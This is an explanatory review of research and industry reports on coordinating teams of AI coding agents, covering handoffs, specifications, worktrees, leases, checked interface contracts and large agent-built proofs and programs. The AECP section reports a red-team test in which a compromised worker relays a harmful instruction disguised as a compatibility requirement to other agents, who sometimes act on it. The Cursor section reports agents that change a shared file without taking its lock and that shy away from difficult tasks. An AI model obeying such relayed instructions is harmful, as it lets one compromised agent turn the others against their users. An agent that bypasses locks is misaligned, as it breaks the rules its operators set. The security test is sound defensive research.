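Taking turns recovered most of what the agents lost by working in parallel. With Opus 4.8, a single handoff from A to B raised the share of contradictory pairs solved from 16 to 54 percent while using about the same number of tokens. Giving each agent a second turn used considerably more tokens and didn't reliably improve the work.

The agent that goes second can still damage the work of the first. On contradictory pairs, it removed at least half of its predecessor's new lines in 23 percent of handoffs. The first request then passed its tests in 37 percent of runs, compared with 73 percent when most of the lines survived. Showing agents the history of earlier changes raised such removals from 15 to 30 percent of handoffs across all pairs, though Mediratta and colleagues had expected it to prevent them. Their records suggest that an agent often mistook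 its predecessor's changes for a failed attempt at its own task and replaced them. The history showed who had made a change, but not the request behind it.

The orchestrator arrangement is the closest to a role-based team. The orchestrator receives both requests, gives each to a subagent, and writes no code itself. With Opus 4.8, it solved only two fewer contradictory pairs and three fewer complementary pairs than the single agent, but it used 58 percent more tokens on contradictory pairs. The open models lost more, about 13 points on each kind. Mediratta and colleagues object that no orchestrator could collect the requests of thousands of independent developers. The objection is fair for a large company, but ChatDev and MetaGPT start from one user's request, so a project manager agent could know everything the user wants.

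The shared file in the table contains only messages, and each agent's code stays in a separate copy until the end. Messages produced small gains on complementary pairs and smaller ones on contradictory pairs. Giving each agent its own inbox instead raised Opus 4.8 to 32 and 77 percent with checkpoints, but used more than twice as many tokens as one agent on contradictory pairs.

The agents usually discussed the right code and often agreed on a solution, at least in the runs with Opus 4.8. But about a third of the messages went unread, and the receiver saw only 21 to 23 percent of them before making its first change. Some runs failed even after the agents agreed on a correct solution, because they changed the formatting of lines or each left the merging to the other.

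In another setting, each agent also received the other's request and an instruction to solve both together. Opus 4.8 then solved 56 percent of the contradictory pairs and 83 percent of the complementary ones. The agents usually assigned the disputed code to one of them, and runs with such an assignment succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for runs without one. In 15 percent of the conversations, one agent wrote everything while the other withdrew. This setting therefore measures partly how well agents communicate and partly how well they go back to working as a single agent. It is an inefficient way to do the latter, since it used 2.74 times as many tokens as the single agent on contradictory pairs.

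### Incomplete specifications

The engineers in the to-do example disagreed because the design document left a choice open. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tests how much a more complete document helps. It builds on Parnas's view that people can develop modules independently only if the interfaces between them are precise, and examines how precise the interfaces must be for agents.

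The experiment used 51 classes from ClassEval, the benchmark on which a waterfall team did worse than direct prompting. Two agents running Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of a class's methods. The instructions told one agent to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries. Neither saw the constructor, the part of a class that sets up its data. A program then joined the two halves. The single agent used for comparison saw the constructor and was not told which data structure to use.

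| Average share of tests passed (%) | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6 | 58.2 |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8 | 43.0 |
| Short descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0 | 36.5 |
| Names and inputs of the methods only | 55.8 | 24.6 |

More detailed descriptions helped multiple agents a lot, but they helped the single agent about as much, so the gap between them stayed near 30 points. A description such as "add to the `job_listings` list" could override an agent's preference for dictionaries, while a vaguer one such as "publish positions" let the agent follow that preference.

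The gap is partly due to the hidden constructor. In a second experiment, Chacón Sartori showed every agent the constructor, and two agents still scored 15.7 points below one agent on average. He takes this as a sign that the opposing preferences didn't create the gap. But the two agents still had those preferences, and an agent could still write list code even though the constructor creates a dictionary. A better test would use two agents without contradictory instructions, which would probably score higher.

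The study also tested whether a third agent could combine two incompatible halves into one class. Given only the names and inputs of the methods, the agent passed 52.7 percent of the tests. A report of the conflicts between the halves made no difference, but the full description raised the result to 88.9 percent, about the same as a single agent with that description.

The conflict report could show that one half used lists and the other dictionaries, but only the full description could show which was right, so Chacón Sartori recommends improving the specification before investing in tools that detect conflicts. The experiment supports that advice for small classes, but the third agent could see and rewrite the whole class. It may have succeeded mostly because it was a single agent with a complete description, and the two drafts may have added nothing. A conflict report could be more useful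 for a project too large for one agent to rewrite.

### From two programmers to a role-based team

These experiments have two programmers work on the same code, which ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgileCoder avoid, so they don't measure how well those frameworks work. No architect agrees on an interface with the pair beforehand, and no tester checks the combined code and sends it back. An architect might have prevented some of the failures by choosing between a list and a dictionary in advance. The study of incomplete specifications comes closest to testing this. In that study, a detailed description more than doubled the pair's score, but the pair still scored below the single agent.

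The tasks also favor one agent, because each fits easily into one context window. Researchers chose them because the changes overlap. Mediratta and colleagues note that their benchmark shows how agents handle conflicts, but not how often conflicts occur in practice. Agents working on a large program with well-separated modules would probably conflict less often, and the work might be too much for a single agent.

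A fairly simple experiment would show what roles add to parallel work. Two programmer agents would implement the same overlapping features with and without an architect who writes the interface contract first, and a single agent would attempt them with the same total budget. CooperBench's tasks would be suitable, but its published comparisons vary only the communication, the tools and the presence of a lead.

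## 2025 to 2026: rules for shared code

Besides exchanging messages, human teams keep shared code consistent by working on branches, assigning each task to one person, agreeing on interfaces, testing every merge, and sometimes putting one person in charge of merging. ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgileCoder could leave out most of this because only one of their roles wrote code. Since 2025, developers of larger agent teams have been adding these practices, with mixed results.

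### Separate copies, merged later

The most common arrangement copies the human practice of branching. Each agent gets its own branch in its own worktree, which is an extra folder that Git attaches to the same repository. The agent edits and tests there without seeing other agents' unfinished work. When it finishes, the framework merges its branch into the shared version, then merges the next agent's.

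Worktrees stop agents from breaking each other's tests, but they hide semantic conflicts until the end. According to *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), these conflicts tend to pile up because each agent works without seeing what the others do. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that the merged code may not even compile. Mediratta and colleagues also gave their parallel agents separate copies of the code, and those agents solved far fewer pairs than a single agent did.

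The alternative is to let all agents work in one folder and prevent them from overwriting each other. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* proposes a system called STORM, which checks each change at the moment of writing:

1. An agent reads `tasks.py` and plans a change.
2. Another agent changes the file in the meantime.
3. The first agent tries to write its change, and STORM rejects it because the agent's view of the code is out of date.
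4. The agent reads the current version and tries again.

Database designers call this optimistic concurrency control, because no agent waits for permission and the system intervenes only after a conflict. STORM's agents also leave structured comments in the code to explain what they are trying to do. Such comments could help agents like those in ParallACT that replaced a predecessor's work because they misunderstood its purpose.

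*CodeCRDT* (2025) goes further and merges all edits automatically, character by character. It uses a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure whose copies end up identical whatever order the changes arrive in. This eliminates textual conflicts, but two agents can still declare the same function twice or disagree about a type, now without the warning a textual conflict would have given. Of the 60 runs checked by hand, out of 600, roughly 5 to 10 percent had such semantic conflicts. The paper also gives rates of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones, which can't average to 10, so the true frequency is unclear.

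### Claims and locks

Human programmers also avoid collisions by deciding in advance who does what. They put their names on tasks in an issue tracker, and some older version control systems let them lock a file so that nobody else can change it.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a very simple version of this to have 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The steps in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* are:

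1. An agent claims a task by adding a text file such as `parse_if_statement.txt` to a shared folder.
2. If two agents claim the same task, Git accepts only one of the files, and the other agent has to choose something else.
3. The agent does the work in its own copy, merges the other agents' changes, uploads the result and deletes the text file.
4. A new session starts with an empty context window and looks for the next task.

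Agents claimed tasks rather than files, so two agents working on different tasks could still change the same file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, had much more trouble with locks. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents of equal rank that claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. They held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents produced only as much as two or three would have. Carlini's agents probably avoided this because an agent that found a task taken could move on instead of waiting.

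Cursor then tried the optimistic check that STORM uses. It was more robust, but the agents started avoiding difficult tasks and making small, safe changes because nobody was responsible for the whole project.

Agents' claims on files work better when software enforces them. In Cho and Lee's *AgentRoom* (2026), two agents sometimes claimed the same files in a chat at the same moment, and neither noticed. This ruined one of two runs. All seven other runs succeeded when agents instead claimed files with a command that returned an error if a file was already taken. Nine runs are far too few to measure the difference, but the result is plausible because an agent can overlook a chat message more easily than a failed command.

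### grite and the scripted agents

*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) combines claims with a record of finished work. Its tool, grite, keeps a task log inside Git. Every action, such as creating, commenting on or closing a task, adds an entry that nobody edits later. Agents exchange entries through ordinary Git commands, without a central server, and copies of the log that have the same entries produce the same task list.

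To claim a task, an agent takes a lease, which is a lock that expires after a set time. This fixes one of Cursor's problems, since a crashed agent can't hold a lease forever. Sarkar compared three sets of rules for agents choosing from a common pool of tasks:

| Rules for 32 agents | Repeated work | Overwritten task records | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
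| Leases | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

The agents in this experiment were scripts, not language models, and the tasks were abstract units without code. The fall to zero also follows almost directly from the rules. Leases stop two scripts from doing a task at the same time, and the scripts skip every task that the log lists as finished, so no task could be repeated.

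The middle row is more useful. A lease ends when the work does, leaving the next agent no sign that the task is finished. Carlini's text files would have the same weakness if his agents couldn't see the finished code.

Grite has not yet been tested with language models, so how much it would help real agents is an open question. Its leases are advisory, so an agent can ignore them, as Cursor's agents ignored their lock. Sarkar suggests that collisions of this kind may partly explain why human reviewers accept fewer pull requests from agents than from people. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

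Even a perfect system of claims controls only who writes, not when other agents read. *CoAgent* describes a case from running online services in which one agent read a service's settings while another was halfway through repairing them. Both agents did what they were assigned, but the result was still wrong. Similarly, in the to-do application, the agent that owns `reminders.py` can read `search.py` just before the owner of `search.py` changes what the function returns.

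### AECP: contracts that the framework checks

Human teams that write connected modules in parallel usually agree on the interfaces first. Agents can do the same, but Khatua and colleagues found that they often didn't build what they had promised. *AECP* (Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol), by Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), therefore has the framework track those promises. Workers can't send each other messages, only structured records that the framework reads.

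A lead agent first divides the project into modules, works out which depend on which, and gives each module one owner. The owner of a module that others need then declares its interface. For the search function in the to-do application, a simplified contract might be:

```
CONTRACT for search.py, owner: worker 1
name       find_tasks, a function
use        find_tasks(tasks: list, word: str)
result     a list of tasks

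# search.py until worker 1 has finished it
def find_tasks(tasks: list, word: str) -> list: ...
```

The last line is a stub, a placeholder that the framework generates from the contract. The rest of the process works as follows:

1. Worker 2 imports the stub, starts writing `reminders.py`, and registers that its code depends on `find_tasks`.
2. Worker 1 submits the finished `search.py`. The framework analyzes the code without running it and compares it with the contract.
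3. If the framework can prove a mismatch, such as a missing input or a dictionary where the contract promises a list, it rejects the file. Worker 1 must change either the code or the contract.
4. If worker 1 changes the contract, the framework marks worker 2 as out of date. Worker 2 can't complete its task until it has read the new version.

Workers also record what they discover. If a worker finds that `getUserProfile` returns nothing for an unknown user, it attaches a note saying so to the function, and the framework shows that note to any worker that opens the function later.

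The contract check covers names, inputs and some types, but not meaning. In the first to-do example of a semantic conflict, `n` changed from a position in the list to a permanent id. Both are whole numbers, so the contract would look the same before and after. The check also compares each module only with its own contract, so worker 2 could still treat the list as a dictionary if it didn't read carefully. But worker 2 can look up the correct type in the contract, while the engineers' design document was too vague to settle it.

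Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on three benchmarks, for 15 combinations in total. In each benchmark, agents build a whole Python library from a written description, and hidden tests check the result. Every team had three workers and the same plan, and the single agent made a plan with the same prompt before coding.

| Average share of tests passed | All 15 combinations | Opus 4.8 on Doc2Repo | Opus 4.8 on NL2Repo |
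|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Team with free messages, shared folder | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Team in separate worktrees, one manager merges | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| AECP team, shared folder | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The team with unrestricted messaging did worse than a single agent. It is the fair baseline for AECP's rules because the two setups differ only in how the workers communicate, and AECP's gain over it is large.

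AECP's advantage over a single agent is much smaller, and it used 46 percent more output tokens. With Opus 4.8, it scored one point lower on Doc2Repo and three points higher on NL2Repo, both within the variation between runs. Xue and colleagues point out that the single agent stopped by itself in 97 percent of runs, so a bigger budget would have gone unused. But the extra tokens could have gone to a second attempt, which they didn't test.

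Results also depend on task difficulty. In one run with Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo, a single agent did best on the easy tasks and slightly better on the medium ones, while AECP did best on the hard ones. When the lead agent could choose the number of workers, it chose one for 39 of the 104 tasks. The average score was 0.66, the same as with three workers on every task, and the work took 19 percent less time.

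The logs show that in 54 percent of the tasks in one set of runs, the framework found at least one submission that violated its contract, although the contracts came from the workers themselves. According to Xue and colleagues, CodeTeam, another contract system, would find such a violation only if a test happened to use the affected call.

Removing free messages also affected security. Xue and colleagues took over one worker and told it to pass a harmful instruction to the others, disguised as a compatibility requirement. With free messages, the instruction reached another worker in 19 of 20 cases, and in 8 of them a worker acted on it. With AECP, the instruction never reached another worker. But they tested only messages, and a compromised worker might write the same instruction into a contract or a code comment.

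### Frequent integration with tests as judge

Of the remedies human teams use, continuous integration catches semantic conflicts most directly. When an agent uploads a change, tests run on the combined code, and the change is kept out if it breaks something that used to work. This doesn't require any information about what either programmer intended.

Carlini made testing mandatory late in the compiler project, after new features had started to break old ones. Agents have no sense of time and may spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that runs only 1 or 10 percent of them. Each agent always gets the same sample, which makes its results comparable over time, and different agents get different samples so that together they cover more of the tests.

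After two weeks, almost 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written 100,000 lines. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites. It still relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off. When Carlini tried to remove such limits, new features and repairs again frequently broke existing features. The tests could keep some of these faulty changes out of the code, but they couldn't help Opus 4.6 find a change that worked.

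Testing every merge also takes time, especially if the merges happen one after another, as they did for the worktree team in the AECP study. In one setup on NL2Repo, that team took 2,614 seconds per project and AECP took 1,056, with almost equal scores of 0.66 and 0.69.

### An agent that merges

On some human projects, one person or a small group integrates everyone's changes. Cursor's two accounts of this role seem to contradict each other. In January 2026, Wilson Lin reported that an integrator agent, responsible for quality control and conflicts, had created more bottlenecks than it solved. Cursor removed it because the workers could handle conflicts themselves. In July, Lin wrote in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that worker agents handle conflicts badly because they tend to overwrite the other change or give up their own. Cursor now sends each conflict to an agent that wrote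 neither side.

However, the integrator's job included quality control, so it could hold up work that had no conflict, while the neutral agent steps in only when two changes collide. The number of agents had also grown. At its busiest, Cursor's earlier system recorded about 1,000 changes an hour in Git. The new one reaches about 1,000 a second, which Git couldn't handle, so Cursor wrote its own version control system.

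Two other changes probably did more than the neutral agent, because they prevent conflicts. Since the locks failed, Cursor has separated planners, which divide up the work, from workers, which write the code. In the newer version, a planner must also ensure that no two parts of the work decide the same question. This is close to Parnas's 1972 advice to give each design decision to one module. When two planners disagree anyway, they record their decisions in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision refers to the document, and the compiler checks that the reference is still valid.

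Cursor tested both systems on the same task, rebuilding the database program SQLite in the language Rust from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system accumulated over 70,000 merge conflicts in less than two hours, and 1,173 agents touched its most contested file. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. The old system's conflicts cast some doubt on the January report that hundreds of workers uploaded to one branch "with minimal conflicts", although the January runs used other models.

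Wilson Lin changed many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show what the neutral agent contributed. It also lacks a formally graded single-agent run. But it does show that rules matter independently of the model. With Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model as worker, both systems eventually passed every test in the SQLite suite, the old one with 64,305 lines and the new one with 9,908.

Agents currently seem to work best in a hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, with a defined request and a defined result. They have trouble as long-term colleagues without a clear order of rank, which is how Cursor's first agents were set up.

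### Shared code as a database

Worktrees, leases, contracts and tests each cover part of the problem. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software that surrounds language models, proposes treating the whole project like a database. A database groups related changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all, and it prevents transactions from spoiling each other's results. The survey calls the equivalent for agents transactional shared program state, which is still an untested proposal.

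Each agent would have to declare what its action depends on. For the engineer who expected a dictionary, the declaration might be:

```
ACTION        write the reminders feature
reads         search.py, design document
versions      search.py 7, design document 2
writes        reminders.py
assumes       find_tasks returns a dictionary of tasks by id
must pass     the tests of search.py and reminders.py, run together
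on conflict   read search.py again and redo the change
```

Before accepting the change, the framework would check whether `search.py` is still at version 7, compare the assumption with what the function now returns, and run the tests on the combined code. If a check failed, it would undo the change or follow the conflict rule. Fu and colleagues want such checks to also cover plans, test results, stored memories and interpretations of the user's request, since an agent's version of any of these can be outdated.

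Parts of this already exist. STORM checks whether an agent's view is current, and AECP records who depends on which contract. The assumption is the difficult line in the declaration, because the framework can compare version numbers by itself but can detect an assumption only if the agent writes it down. The architect assumed one date format without recognizing it as a decision, and so would have left the line empty. Declaring everything an agent reads could also cause a lot of repeated work in a busy project, because one change to a file that many agents read would force them all to start again.

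### Targets that a computer can check

The largest agent teams have worked on mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which the computer checks every step. Dozens of agents wrote the proof's 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The Prove2Me platform solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so any agent could look up which statements were ready to prove. Each statement had its own file, so agents rarely had reason to edit the same one.

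Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, repeated the proof two months later without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers each had a separate machine and a Git branch, and a grader checked their submissions to the common version. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database, whose transactions prevent simultaneous claims from conflicting. The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first effort, and produced a proof a seventh as long. However, it had a newer model and a head start that included 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The result therefore shows that general tools can be enough, but not that they are better than Prove2Me.

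Axiom Math used about as many agents as the first Fermat project for a much longer proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills about 15,000 pages in the original articles. The formalization has 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the agents started from a blueprint and that the work uncovered a problem in one of the published arguments.

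Lean suits large teams because a theorem's statement is a complete interface contract. An agent that uses a theorem needs to know only its statement, and Lean rejects any proof that doesn't establish it. Two agents can therefore prove neighboring theorems in different styles without harm. The contract for `find_tasks` is much weaker, because a function can return a list, as required, and still return the wrong tasks. However, Lean can't check whether a definition means what mathematicians intend. Martin and colleagues gave their agents the definitions in advance.

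Software projects rarely have such a target, but the compiler project shows how much one helps. While there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could pick one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, and all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini could test whether the kernel worked, but that didn't show which part was wrong. So he compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If that kernel failed, the fault was in the selection, and further rounds narrowed it down. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files. A check therefore seems most useful to a team if it can judge the pieces separately.

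The agents in Cursor's SQLite project had an unusually exact manual, and Rust's compiler rejects many mismatches between files, so the project isn't a clear counterexample even though the agents didn't know that the test suite existed. SQLite's source code is also public, so the models had probably seen it in training. Cursor's earlier attempt at a web browser had no comparable check. The agents wrote over a million lines in about a week, and *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive as writing that the result "kind of works". The browser was probably harder to build, and Cursor used older models for it, so comparing the two projects doesn't isolate the effect of having an exact target.

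When agents rewrite an existing program, the old version shows what the new one should do. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that 64 copies of a prerelease Fable 5 did most of the work of moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. They wrote over a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. All of these projects except the browser had a precise description of the result, a reference to compare with, or both. Their builders chose which projects to publish, so failed attempts at vaguer tasks may never have become public.

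### Specifications and agile roles again

The large projects have revived interest in writing the specification first. Wilson Lin expects engineers to work with teams of agents in units of specifications, much as they once worked in lines of code. He thinks the scarce part is the right description of what people want.

Tools for ordinary projects follow the same idea. GitHub's Spec Kit, which appeared in 2025, leads a coding agent through a specification, a technical plan and a list of tasks before it writes any code. The BMAD Method, an open-source collection of instructions, gives its agents agile job titles such as product manager, architect and developer. Both are closer to MetaGPT than to Scrum, since each document is the basis for the next. The main difference from the 2023 MetaGPT is that a person can correct each document before the agent continues.

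The closest controlled experiments didn't test these tools, but their results suggest when such documents should help. Full descriptions helped Chacón Sartori's pairs of agents, while rewriting an already exact description probably hurt the waterfall team that Shafin and colleagues tested. A specification is therefore more likely to be worth the effort when the request is vague or several agents have to build on it. To measure the effect of Spec Kit or BMAD, a researcher could give one agent the same vague requests with and without the documents, then repeat the test with a team.

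Cursor's result can't replace that test. SQLite's manual describes a finished product that people have used and corrected for many years, and most teams starting a new program have no comparable manual to give their agents.
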